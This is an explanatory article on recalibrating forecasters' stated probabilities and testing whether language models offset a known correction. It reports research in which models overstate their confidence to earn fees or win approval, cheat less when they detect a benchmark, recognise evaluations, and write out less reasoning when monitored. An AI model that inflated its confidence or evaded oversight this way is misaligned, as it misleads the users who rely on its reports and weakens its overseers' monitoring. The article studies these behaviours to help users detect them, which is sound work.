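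### Why the inverse map can't be assumed

A forecaster scored on her corrected report does best to invert the map. This is harder than anything in the urn experiment, where participants only had to repeat a probability they had just read, and it earns her very little. Suppose the binarized rule pays her for the corrected report, and she believes 80% and should report 69% under a slope of √3. If she ignores the map and reports 80%, her chance of winning $8 is 1.4 percentage points lower than if she reports 69%, a loss of about 11 cents. If she adjusts nearly halfway and reports 75%, she loses about 4 cents.

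With so little at stake, people may ignore the map, adjust by feel or hedge. Hedging is easy to mistake for pre-compensation, because both move reports toward 50% when the map pushes probabilities toward 0% or 100%. The coin-jar advisers had more to gain and reacted strongly, but they didn't make the most profitable adjustment either.

If some forecasters offset the recalibration map and others ignore it, a user who pools their reports can't recover their beliefs by assuming that everyone offset it. A raw report of 69% could come from someone who believes 80% and offset the map, or from someone who believes 69% and ignored it. If both are equally common and well calibrated, events with a raw report of 69% happen about 75% of the time. The user can learn that average from new records, but it will be about five points too low for the first group and five points too high for the second, and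 it will change whenever more forecasters learn how the map works.

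## Whether language models adjust their stated confidence

People who learn how their advice will be used often change it, but they rely on intuition rather than calculation. A language model can change its stated confidence because of information in its prompt about what the report will lead to, or because training rewarded some confidence levels more than others. An adjustment learned in training stays in the model even if the conversation contains no mention of a correction, whereas one caused by the prompt can disappear when the prompt changes.

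### A fee for being trusted

In *The Confidence Game*, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The prompt stated the model's chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%, so a false report couldn't come from poor self-knowledge. The model had to report one of those two numbers. Given the payoffs, a rational user would delegate only if the chance of success was above 60%. The game had two rounds, and the researchers varied how much the first fee counted and how far the user trusted the agent's honesty and ability. They ran each of 100 situations 20 times at each chance of success and got 3,999 usable answers.

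The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, reporting 85% on 98% of the tasks where that figure was correct. It overstated its chances at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations, and 90% of the time in the worst one.

The prompt invited this behavior by labeling the model "STRATEGIC", stating that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and instructing it to maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore shows what the model does when asked to pursue a fee, but doesn't measure how often it would overstate its confidence without being asked.

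The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. When the first fee made up 65% of the payoff and the user trusted the agent enough to act on a high report, a strategic agent should always claim 85%. The model did so on 72% of the hard tasks. Its estimates of the payoff from each report, which the prompt asked it to write down, help explain the difference. Excluding ties, the model chose the report with the higher estimated payoff 95% of the time, but its estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to accept a high report, it put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. When its reputation was safe whatever happened, it valued the next fee at less than half its true worth. The model seems to have exaggerated less because it misjudged the user, so a model that predicted the user's behavior better might overstate more often.

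The rate of false high reports varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions, and the headline figure comes from the version with the lowest rate. In a comparison of matched situations, telling the model that the user was rational made almost no difference, but also asking it to predict the user's decision lowered the rate by 21 percentage points. The model therefore has no single rate of exaggeration, and a recalibration map fitted under one prompt may not suit another.

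A prompt's wording can shift a model's stated confidence even without a fee. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models an answer to a multiple-choice question and asked how likely it was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was only 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. If a user fits a recalibration map to a model's confidence in its own answers and then applies it to answers pasted in from elsewhere, the map will probably lower the confidence too much.

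### The same game with real questions

*The Confidence Game* also gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that it had to judge its own chance of being right. The study collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions, with one answer in each pair given when the question was asked plainly and the other when it was asked inside the game. The model could now report any confidence from 0 to 1.

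| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Correct answers when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Reports at multiples of 10% | 10% | 94% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but exaggeration explains only part of the increase. Stated confidence rose by 3.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 6.1. The researchers don't know why the model answered less accurately in the game. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason first.

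The loss of resolution is a bigger problem for recalibration than the larger gap between confidence and accuracy. A recalibration map could lower the top reports from about 98% to 74%, which would be right on average. But 56% of the reports in the game were exactly 100%, and a map must give them all the same corrected number. When the model was simply asked for its confidence, it used more of the scale and separated its right answers from its wrong ones about twice as well.

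On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 60%, it stated 60% or more in the game 65% of the time. This is close to the 62% rate of false high reports in the artificial game under the same style of prompt. Some of the increase may be chance, because a model that gives an unusually low number the first time tends to give a higher one the second time. The experiment also covers only one model, one set of questions and the first round of the game.

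### What a better-informed user can recover

Knowing that an agent exaggerates only partly protects a user from its false reports. The researchers used the false reports from the artificial game to calculate how much two users would lose. One believes every report. The other knows how often the agent misreports and how common honest and able agents are, and makes the best possible decision from each report. On average, the trusting user loses 68% of the gain an honest agent would have provided. The well-informed user avoids only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to avoid the rest.

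Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are easy, with an 85% chance of success, the rest are hard, with a 15% chance, and the agent misreports at the measured rates. Tasks it reports at 85% then succeed 76% of the time. A user who knows this still delegates them, because 76% is above the 60% they need. They delegate the same tasks as a user who trusts the reports, including more than half of the hard ones, and both get about 27% less benefit than they would from an honest agent. If only half of the tasks are easy, those reported at 85% succeed just under 60% of the time. The informed user then stops delegating, which avoids the failures but also means they get no benefit from the agent.

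The recoverable part of the loss falls from 41% when one agent in ten is honest to 5% when nine in ten are. When most agents are honest, a high report is usually good enough to act on even after correction, so the well-informed user rarely acts differently.

Knowing how agents misreport can hurt a user who is wrong about which agents they face. If every agent is strategic and more than 73% of them are able, a user who trusts the reports does better than one who corrects them but underestimates the agents' ability, because the second user turns down work that would probably have succeeded.

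The researchers calculated these losses rather than observing them in real users. They measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that a strategic agent always claims high confidence in the second. That assumption accounts for about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss. The split between recoverable and unrecoverable losses also depends on the payoffs, so the 71% figure shouldn't be applied to other systems.

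### Spelled-out payoffs and inferred ones

Describing a recalibration map to a model and leaving it to work out its best report may have much less effect than telling it what each report would earn. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared describing a rule with spelling out the payoffs, although it studied explanations rather than confidence.

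In one set of experiments, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer. A checker changes one part at a time, measures how often the answer changes, and penalizes the squared difference between that frequency and the rating. The checker can test only some of the parts. If it tests highly rated parts more often, a model can escape the penalties by rating everything 0. Even honest ratings lose points when checked, because the checker measures each part's influence from only three changes. For a part that alters the answer half the time, the expected penalty for an honest rating is 0.083. If the checker chooses parts regardless of their ratings, the model can't avoid checks by lowering its ratings, and honest ratings give the lowest expected penalty.

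Zhang and colleagues gave five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families a menu of possible ratings. When the prompt listed each option's expected reward, the models nearly always chose to rate everything 0 if high ratings attracted checks, and to rate honestly if they didn't. When the prompt described how the checker worked but left out the rewards, the models responded much less to the change in rule.

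The version with rewards is a weak test of strategy, because the prompt listed the rewards and told the models to pick the option with the highest one. The version without rewards is closer to the situation of a forecaster who hears about a correction. In a third experiment, the models played repeated rounds and saw their running scores. Their ratings moved in the direction the rewards favored, most clearly for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Feedback can therefore partly make up for a model's failure to work out the incentive in advance.

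A prompt can also specify which numbers a model should report. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to rate the importance of every part between 0.85 and 0.95, or between 0.05 and 0.15, the ratings matched the checker's results less well in both cases. Models that follow such targets for importance ratings would probably follow them for confidence too. If a developer adds a line asking for confidence of around 90%, a recalibration map fitted to earlier reports may fail, even if the model has no expectation about how anyone will correct its answers.

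### Naming the scoring rule

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models change their probabilities when told how their answers will be scored. In four medical tasks, they described a patient to the model and asked for the probability of a condition, such as diabetes or structural heart disease. One prompt asked only for the probability, and another also described the Brier score as the scoring rule. The table compares the typical difference between answers to the two prompts with the variation among a model's repeated answers to the first prompt.

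| Model | Variation under the plain prompt | Difference when the prompt names the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Naming the score changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers no more than asking again did. Llama-4 Scout's answers moved by 0.218, which is more than chance would explain, though the table makes the effect look larger than it is. Two independent answers with a standard deviation of 0.097 typically differ by about 0.137, so it is fairer to compare 0.218 with 0.137 than with 0.097. These figures measure only the size of the movement, not whether Llama's new answers were better or worse.

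An honest model should not change its probabilities when told it will be scored with the Brier score, because that score is strictly proper. A model that ignores the sentence about scoring won't change them either, so the stable results don't show that GPT-5 took the incentive into account. A sharper test would be to tell the model it will be scored on the absolute difference between its probability and the outcome, which rewards overstating certainty. Only a model that ignores the scoring rule or answers honestly despite it would then keep its answer.

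Yamin and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities left out information that their decisions contained. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether it would diagnose the patient with the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability captured everything the model used, knowing its decision wouldn't help predict whether the patient had the condition. But adding the decision reduced the average squared prediction error by 15% for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the others, although the smaller figures are partly within the range of chance. Even after recalibration with isotonic regression, the probabilities still lacked information that the decisions contained. Nobody had offered these models a fee, so the missing information isn't proof of a strategic motive.

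No model in these experiments was told that its probability would pass through a stated recalibration map. The more relevant evidence suggests that only describing the map would have a weak or uneven effect, because the model would have to infer that it should report the number the map would convert into its actual estimate. A prompt that listed the corrected number for every possible report, and specified which one to aim for, would probably lead the model to pre-compensate much more. Models that reason better may need less help, so weak adjustment by one model is little evidence that its successor will also adjust weakly.

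### Training on the corrected number

Training can produce pre-compensation without the model having to work anything out, if the developer applies a map before calculating the reward.

Suppose the recalibration map has the usual slope of √3, and a model answers 80% of a group of similar questions correctly, but its stated confidence varies from one attempt to the next. The best report is 69%, and the table compares its average Brier penalty with the penalties for three others.

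| Raw report | Corrected report | Penalty if training scores the raw report | Penalty if training scores the corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| 69% | 80% | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.160 | 0.174 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.170 | 0.192 |

The best report can't be identified from a single question, because a higher report gets a smaller penalty when the answer is right and a larger one when it is wrong. Over 100 questions, a raw report of 69% leads to a total penalty of 16.0 after correction, compared with 17.4 for a raw report of 80%. Training therefore gradually makes 69% more common, and the model may continue to report 69% to users who don't know about the map.

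A recalibration map that the user applies only after training doesn't have this effect, because the developer has already calculated every reward from the raw reports. If the model is calibrated at 80%, the user may wrongly change its report to 92%, but the model can't respond unless it learns about the map from a prompt or document, or the recalibrated numbers affect later training.

Recalibration can affect a model's stated confidence indirectly. A developer might train several versions of a model on raw confidence, apply the same correction to all of them and release the one with the best corrected score. If the correction raises confidence, a version that gives 69% on some questions could beat one that gives 80%, even though the second version's raw confidence is better calibrated. Users' ratings can have a similar effect if users see the corrected confidence before rating answers and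 the developer trains the next version on those ratings.

### Selecting reports that win approval

Lovén and colleagues tested a related effect with Best-of-N sampling, in which a system produces N outputs for the same task and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. In their theory, the reward combines a Brier score with a payoff for getting approval to act. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of success, and approval requires a report of at least 80% and is worth 0.04 in units of the Brier score. If the model's outputs include reports of 65%, 75%, 82% and 95%, the 82% report has the highest expected reward. The system therefore keeps an exaggerated report, even if the model produced it by chance.

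Lovén and colleagues tested five predictions across 540 configurations and confirmed all of them. The effects ranged from 1.10 to 5.35 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual standards. The highest figures come from analyzing each output separately, which they warn makes the effects look larger than averaging over each task does. The results held when they repeated the experiment on two more families of open-weight models, with the procedure fixed in advance.

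These results show that selection can inflate confidence without deliberate planning by the model. However, selection can cause some inflation even when approval is not rewarded, because the experiment scored each report against what happened, and outputs that are both right and confident score best. Inflation therefore supports the theory only to the extent that it grows with the reward for approval.

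Best-of-N sampling also differs from training, which changes the model itself. Lovén and colleagues prove that each training update raises a model's average report if that average is honest and the reports vary symmetrically around it, with those near the average the most common. Higher reports win approval more often than lower ones, while reports equally far above and below the average incur the same Brier penalty. The result holds for any positive reward for approval, but they note exceptions when reports vary in less regular ways.

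### Training with a proper score

Training with the Brier score should push a model toward honest confidence if nobody rewards approval or applies a recalibration map before scoring. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. Calibration error fell, but the model became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

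The cause seems to be that the model rarely reported low confidence. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models reported confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training uses only the reports that a model produces, and Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward any report is proportional to how often the model already makes it. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model reports 95% confidence on 99 of 100 attempts and 60% on the other. The push toward 60% is then about one twenty-fifth as strong as it would be if the model reported the two numbers equally often.

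The trained model varied its stated confidence among a few high values, which was enough to improve its average calibration. Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A recalibration map fitted to the easier problems would leave the model badly overconfident on the harder ones.

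The same obstacle could slow pre-compensation. If a model almost always reports 80%, training will seldom sample a report of 69%, even though 69% would get a higher reward after correction, and the difference in reward is small. A model that adjusts little early in training may therefore adjust more later, especially if the developer makes its reports more varied.

Wang and colleagues made the model's stated confidence levels more varied by first training it on examples with confidence targets. They generated 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, but right answers now have higher targets than wrong ones. They also chose equal numbers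 of examples at each target level so that the training would cover the whole scale.

Starting from this version improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, on a collection of 16 benchmarks. Accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a proper score works better when the model already reports a wide range of confidence levels. A recalibration map fitted to the original model would need to be refitted after this training.

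### Practice without retraining

Models can also change their reported confidence after seeing their own scores in the prompt. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of a game in which they answered a question, stated a confidence and were scored by a strictly proper logarithmic rule. A confidence of 90% earned 55 points for a right answer and lost 87 for a wrong one, while 99% earned 60 or lost 187. They then put the record of the game at the start of the prompt for new questions and told the model to think step by step.

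| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Practice record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

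The two methods together cut the average calibration error by 58%, but most of that came from step-by-step reasoning, which made more of the answers correct. The practice record reduced the error by 0.032 on its own and by 0.036 when added to reasoning, though in the second case it also slightly reduced the separation between right and wrong answers. Results varied by model. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the practice record alone gave the lowest calibration error, 0.080 compared with 0.101 without it, but the separation fell from 0.720 to 0.684.

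Besides scores, the record listed the model's average confidence and accuracy so far after each round, and labeled the model overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The models may have reacted to the label rather than learned from winning and losing points. Fang and colleagues scored the raw confidence, so their game taught the models to report their confidence honestly rather than to offset a correction.

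An honest improvement in a model's calibration makes an existing recalibration map wrong. If the practice record leads a model to lower its confidence from 90% to an accurate 70%, a map fitted to turn 90% into 70% will lower the new 70% to 58%. The user has to refit the map with the practice record in the prompt or stop using the map.

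## Testing for adjustment and keeping the correction valid

Published experiments can't tell a user how a particular forecaster or model will react to a correction, so the user has to find out. It makes sense to start with the checks that need no outcomes:

1. List what the forecaster can know about the recalibration map and what she gains from the corrected number.
2. Ask the same questions with and without a description of the map, and compare the reports.
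3. Choose how much to disclose, how strongly to correct and when to refit.
4. Decide in advance which changes will take the map out of use.

### What the forecaster can know and gain

A forecaster can deliberately offset a map only if she has some information about it. With a language model, the user should search for such information in the instructions, the documents the model reads and any web pages its tools can open. The user should also ask the developer whether training, or the choice between model versions, ever used corrected confidence. Less obviously, corrected numbers can also reveal the map if the forecaster sees them. If she learns that the user read her 69% as 80%, she can divide the log odds of 80% by those of 69% to get the slope, 1.73. If the map also has an intercept, she needs two pairs of original and corrected probabilities.

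To find out what the forecaster gains, the user can ask what would change for her if the corrected number were ten points higher or lower. If nothing would change, her only reason to offset the recalibration map is to have the user read her own number. If she would always welcome a higher number, she has a reason to exaggerate whichever way the map moves her reports. Lovén and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that states 92% confidence before committing a change. If the developer won't say whether training rewarded the agent for committing changes without approval, it is safer to assume that it did.

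### The disclosure test

The user then asks the same questions in three versions. The first doesn't mention a correction. The second describes the map truthfully, for example by saying that the user will multiply the log odds by √3, which moves reports away from 50%. The third says that the user will divide the log odds by √3, which moves reports toward 50%. The wording of the two descriptions should differ only in the direction.

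A model should get each version in a separate conversation so that it can't copy its earlier answer. People remember their answers, so the user has to assign each person to one version at random and compare the groups. A user who doesn't want to deceive anyone can make the third version's description true as well by applying the opposite map to its questions.

The table shows what a forecaster who would normally say 80% reports under each hypothesis.

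| What the forecaster does | No mention | True description | False description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the description | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Offsets the map in full | 80% | 69% | 92% |
| Becomes more cautious at any mention of calibration | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Becomes more cautious and offsets the map | 80% | 66% | 88% |
| Takes the map as advice and corrects herself | 80% | 92% | 69% |

With only the true description, a fall from 80% to 76% could reflect general caution or a weak attempt to offset the map. General caution is plausible because people in the urn experiment misreported more often once they knew the details of their payment. The false description separates the two explanations because, under it, caution again lowers the 80% while offsetting raises it.

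With many questions, the user can measure both effects. For each description, the user fits a straight line that predicts the log odds of the reports made with the description from the log odds of those made without it. Call the two slopes s(true) and s(false). Then

strength of offsetting = √(s(false) / s(true))

general effect = √(s(true) × s(false))

The strength of offsetting is 1 if the forecaster ignores the direction of the map, √3 if she fully offsets it, and below 1 if she takes it as advice. The general effect is below 1 if any mention of calibration moves her reports toward 50%. Random variation between a model's answers largely cancels out of the first formula, but it also lowers both slopes, which can look like caution, so the user should average several answers to each question.

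The test should include questions for which the model's usual answers fall on both sides of 50%. If they are all around 80%, a model that lowers every probability when it is told about calibration will seem to be offsetting an extremizing map. On a question where it would normally say 20%, offsetting raises the report to 31%, but a general lean toward no lowers it. Questions near 50% are of little use because neither map changes them much.

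The closest published experiment to this test concerns safety decisions rather than probabilities. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied AI agents that meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's objective shifted their success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A test that uses only a vague notice, such as "your answers may be adjusted", could therefore miss a reaction that a specific description of the adjustment would reveal.

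A bare mention can change how some models behave, though. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Fable model a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on a single task, which was chosen because earlier tests suggested it would be revealing. It is still a good reason to repeat the disclosure test whenever the model changes.

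A negative result also depends on how fully the prompt explains the correction. Models responded more strongly to a rule when the prompt spelled out the payoffs, so it is worth also testing a version that lists the corrected number for every possible report. If a model offsets the correction only in that version, it may start doing so in actual use once someone gives it such a list.

### How many questions the test needs

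Comparing reports takes far fewer questions than comparing reports with outcomes. For either test, the approximate number is

questions needed = 7.85 × variance / shift²

The factor 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the usual significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the stated size (the power).

Suppose events that the forecaster puts at 80% used to happen 80% of the time, and the user wants to know whether the frequency has moved by five points. Each outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the user needs 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 500 resolved questions. If the user doesn't already know the old frequency and has to estimate it from a second group of questions, they need about 1,000 in each group.

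If the user compares two reports on each question, one with the description and one without, and the differences have a standard deviation of ten points (a variance of 0.01), detecting the same five-point shift takes about 31 questions. It takes 34 if the user also has to estimate the standard deviation. The user can make this comparison before any of the questions resolve.

| Shift to detect | Resolved questions, at 80% | Paired reports |
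|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,140 | 196 |
| 5 points | 502 | 31 |
| 10 points | 126 | 8 |

Ten points may be optimistic for a language model. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, two Llama-4 Scout answers to the same prompt typically differed by about 14 points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point shift takes about 59 questions. Averaging four answers per version reduces this to about 15, if the description affects every question similarly. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, as they do when fitting a map.

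The user should name the comparison between the true and false descriptions as the main one before looking at the data. Offsetting moves the two sets of reports apart, while a general reaction affects both.

A test that finds no shift may have missed one. With 31 pairs and an average difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to +3.5 points. Paired reports can show whether the forecaster reacts to the map, but outcomes are needed to check whether the corrected number is right.

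### Checking resolution as well

A model's reports can bunch together without changing their average. Suppose a model used to say 70% for half of its answers and 90% for the other half, and was calibrated at both levels. After reading about the correction, it says 80% for all of them. Its average report is the same and it is still calibrated, but its reports no longer distinguish the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

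Detecting the problem from outcomes takes about 470 resolved questions, because it worsens the Brier score by only 0.01. The user can detect it much sooner from the reports themselves, by counting how many different numbers the model states under each version of the prompt and checking whether the questions stay in the same order. A narrower range alone is not a bad sign, because a forecaster who offsets an extremizing map also moves her reports closer together, but she keeps them in order.

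The user can also repeat Yamin and colleagues' check of whether a model's decisions add predictive information beyond its stated probability. If they add more after the model has read about the map, its reports now leave out something that still guides its decisions. Passing the check doesn't prove that the reports are honest. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that acted at random and stated random probabilities would also pass, so they also test whether decisions shift systematically as the stated probability rises.

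### Choosing a policy

The user should decide how to handle the map based on the results of these tests. It makes sense to start by scoring the raw reports with a proper rule, because this can be combined with any of the other policies.

| Policy | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score raw reports only | The forecaster gains nothing from the corrected number | A stake in the decision can outweigh the score |
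| Publish a fixed map | Many people have to interpret the same reports | The forecaster can offset it exactly, and it goes out of date |
| Withhold the map | The forecaster never sees corrected numbers | She may guess the map and offset it by the wrong amount |
| Refit on a schedule | Her errors drift for reasons unrelated to the map | If she offsets every new map, the slope keeps growing |
| Rely on the report less than the best fit suggests | Forecasters want a high number and differ in how much they exaggerate | The user will be tempted to go back to the best fit |

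Withholding the map from a language model's prompt is easy, but it doesn't help if the developer used the map in training. Withholding it also prevents people affected by the corrected numbers from checking them. If the disclosure test shows no offsetting, the user loses little by publishing the map. If it shows strong offsetting by a forecaster who wants the user to read her own number, refitting is the worst choice, because it starts the spiral toward ever steeper maps.

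### Why a weaker rule can be more accurate

The case for relying on reports less than the data suggest comes from Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. They consider a decision-maker who rates people, websites or products using data that those being rated can manipulate. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by quality, but site owners adjust their pages to rank higher, and some are better at it than others. In the model,

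observed value = true value + slope × gaming ability

The slope is how strongly the rating depends on the observed value. A steeper rule makes manipulation more worthwhile, so the data then reflect gaming ability more and true value less. Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which true value and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. The average squared error of the rating is then

(1 − slope)² + slope⁴

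The first term is the loss from relying too little on the data, and the second is the loss from the manipulation that relying on the data encourages.

| Rule | Slope | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the best fit from before anyone manipulated | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit until the slope settles | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commit to the best slope | 0.59 | 0.289 |

In this case, once people respond to the rule fitted to honest data, using it is no better than ignoring the data. If the user refits after each response, the slope goes from 1 to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and so on until it settles at 0.68. At that point the rule fits the data people produce in response to it, but a slightly flatter rule is still more accurate. Flattening the rule slightly worsens the fit very little, because error changes slowly near its minimum, and the reduction in manipulation improves accuracy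 by more.

The user has to commit to the flatter rule. With a slope of 0.59, people manipulate less, and a new regression on their data would give a slope of 0.74. If the user switches to that slope, the manipulation returns. Commitment also makes sense only for a user whose rule affects behavior. A company that buys access to a widely used model probably can't change how the model reports by flattening its own rule, so it would lose accuracy without reducing manipulation.

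Flattening a recalibration map can weaken or strengthen the correction, depending on whether the best-fitting slope is above or below 1, the slope that leaves forecasts unchanged. If the best-fitting slope is √3, flattening the map moves the slope toward 1 and weakens the correction. If the forecaster is overconfident and the best-fitting slope is 0.5, flattening it to 0.4, for example, strengthens the correction. In both cases, the corrected probability depends less on the forecaster's stated probability.

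The model also gives a rough guide to how far to lower the slope. When true value and gaming ability are unrelated, the best slope is at most about 21% below the slope at which refitting settles. For example, if refitting settles at a slope of √3, a report of 69% becomes 80%. Cutting that slope by a fifth would turn the same report into 75%.

Frankel and Kartik's argument applies to forecasters who want a higher number, such as an agent seeking approval. It doesn't help with a forecaster who wants the user to end up with her own probability, since she can offset a flat map as easily as a steep one. The argument also depends on forecasters differing in how much they exaggerate. If they all added the same amount, the user could subtract it and lose nothing, except on a scale with an upper limit, like probability, where exaggerated reports can bunch at the top. A version of the result holds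 there too. Frankel and Kartik consider only straight-line rules, and their advice can reverse if the user values the ability to game the rule, as an employer might value the effort behind a test score.

### A running correction with a guarantee

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a method of the same name that refits after every outcome and works for any sequence of forecasts and events. The user replaces each probability the forecaster gives with the frequency of events on all previous occasions when she gave that probability. If she has said 69% ten times and eight of those events happened, her next 69% becomes 80%. The first time she gives a particular probability, the user can replace it with any probability.

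After t forecasts that use N different numbers, the corrected Brier score satisfies

corrected Brier score ≤ raw Brier score − calibration error + N × (ln t + 1)/t

As the last term shrinks, the correction removes at least the whole calibration error. Foster and Hart prove this without assuming that the events are independent, that the forecaster is honest or that her habits are stable. The result holds even if an adversary chooses both the forecasts and the outcomes, so it covers a forecaster who reacts to the correction. The procedure uses only which past forecasts match the current one, so it works just as well if she says "likely" or "doubtful" instead of giving a number.

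The bound shrinks slowly. For a forecaster who uses the 11 multiples of 10%, the last term is 0.087 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.011 after 10,000. It falls below 0.0064, the improvement that extremizing gave the AIA Forecaster, after about 20,000. These are worst cases, and the values on ordinary data are usually lower, but a fitted line will often do better on a short record.

The guarantee also leaves out several things that matter to the user:

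- It takes the forecaster's sorting of events as given. If she responds to the correction by saying 80% for everything, calibeating matches the best that anyone can do with a constant report. It doesn't restore the reports she would have made otherwise.
- It needs a forecaster who repeats herself. If every report is a new number, such as 68.3% or 71.9%, there are no past occasions to learn from. The user has to round first, which loses some resolution.
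- It concerns the average over the whole record. Suppose 80 of the first 100 events at 69% happened, and then the forecaster improves, so that 69 of the next 100 happen. The running frequency is 74.5%, which is too high for her current reports, and the user should have restarted the count.
- The corrected forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart also give a version that ensures calibration, but it has to choose some forecasts at random.

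The procedure also needs the outcome of every forecast, but some users never learn what would have happened on the tasks they rejected. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes extensions that use the log loss or draw on several forecasters at once. It also notes that a procedure can achieve calibration without any information about the events, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

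### When to refit

Before using the map, a user should write down the conditions under which they will stop trusting it. Four kinds of change should trigger a review.

| Change | What to check first |
|---|---|
| New model version | Put the same unresolved questions to the old and new versions, and repeat the disclosure test |
| New prompt | Compare reports under the old and new prompts |
| New reward in training | Ask whether approval or corrected confidence now affects the reward, then treat it as a new version |
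| New mix of questions | Compare outcomes for each type of question |

For the first three, a user can detect a five-point shift within a day from about 31 paired reports. The questions should be unresolved, because a newer model may have learned the answers to resolved ones in training. If the reports have shifted, the user should stop applying the old map until there are enough new outcomes. If they haven't shifted, the map may still be wrong, since a new version can be right more often at the same stated confidence.

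A change in the mix of questions may not show up in the reported probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% on both easy tasks, where it is right 90% of the time, and hard tasks, where it is right 60% of the time. If the two are equally common, the 80% should be corrected to 75%. If hard tasks grow to three-quarters of the total, it should be corrected to 67.5%, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

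The user can also monitor outcomes for unannounced changes, but frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If nothing changes in a year, twelve separate monthly tests at the 5% level still have a 46% chance of raising at least one alarm. Using a stricter level for each test, or testing less often, reduces the risk of refitting the correction to noise.

Before adopting a new map, the user should test it on questions that came later than the ones used to fit it. Yuan and colleagues trained their system only on questions that had resolved before the validation questions came out, and tested it on still later ones. Their results suggest that users who can't keep a map up to date could instead average several runs, which requires no record of past outcomes. The borrowed slope of √3 made the GPT-5.1 forecaster worse, but averaging ten runs improved its Brier score by 6.6%. A second model trained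 to reconcile forecasts on related questions improved the score by 9.3%, but that model also has to be kept up to date by retraining.

### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that a model reports its confidence the same way in tests as in use. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents wrote out noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

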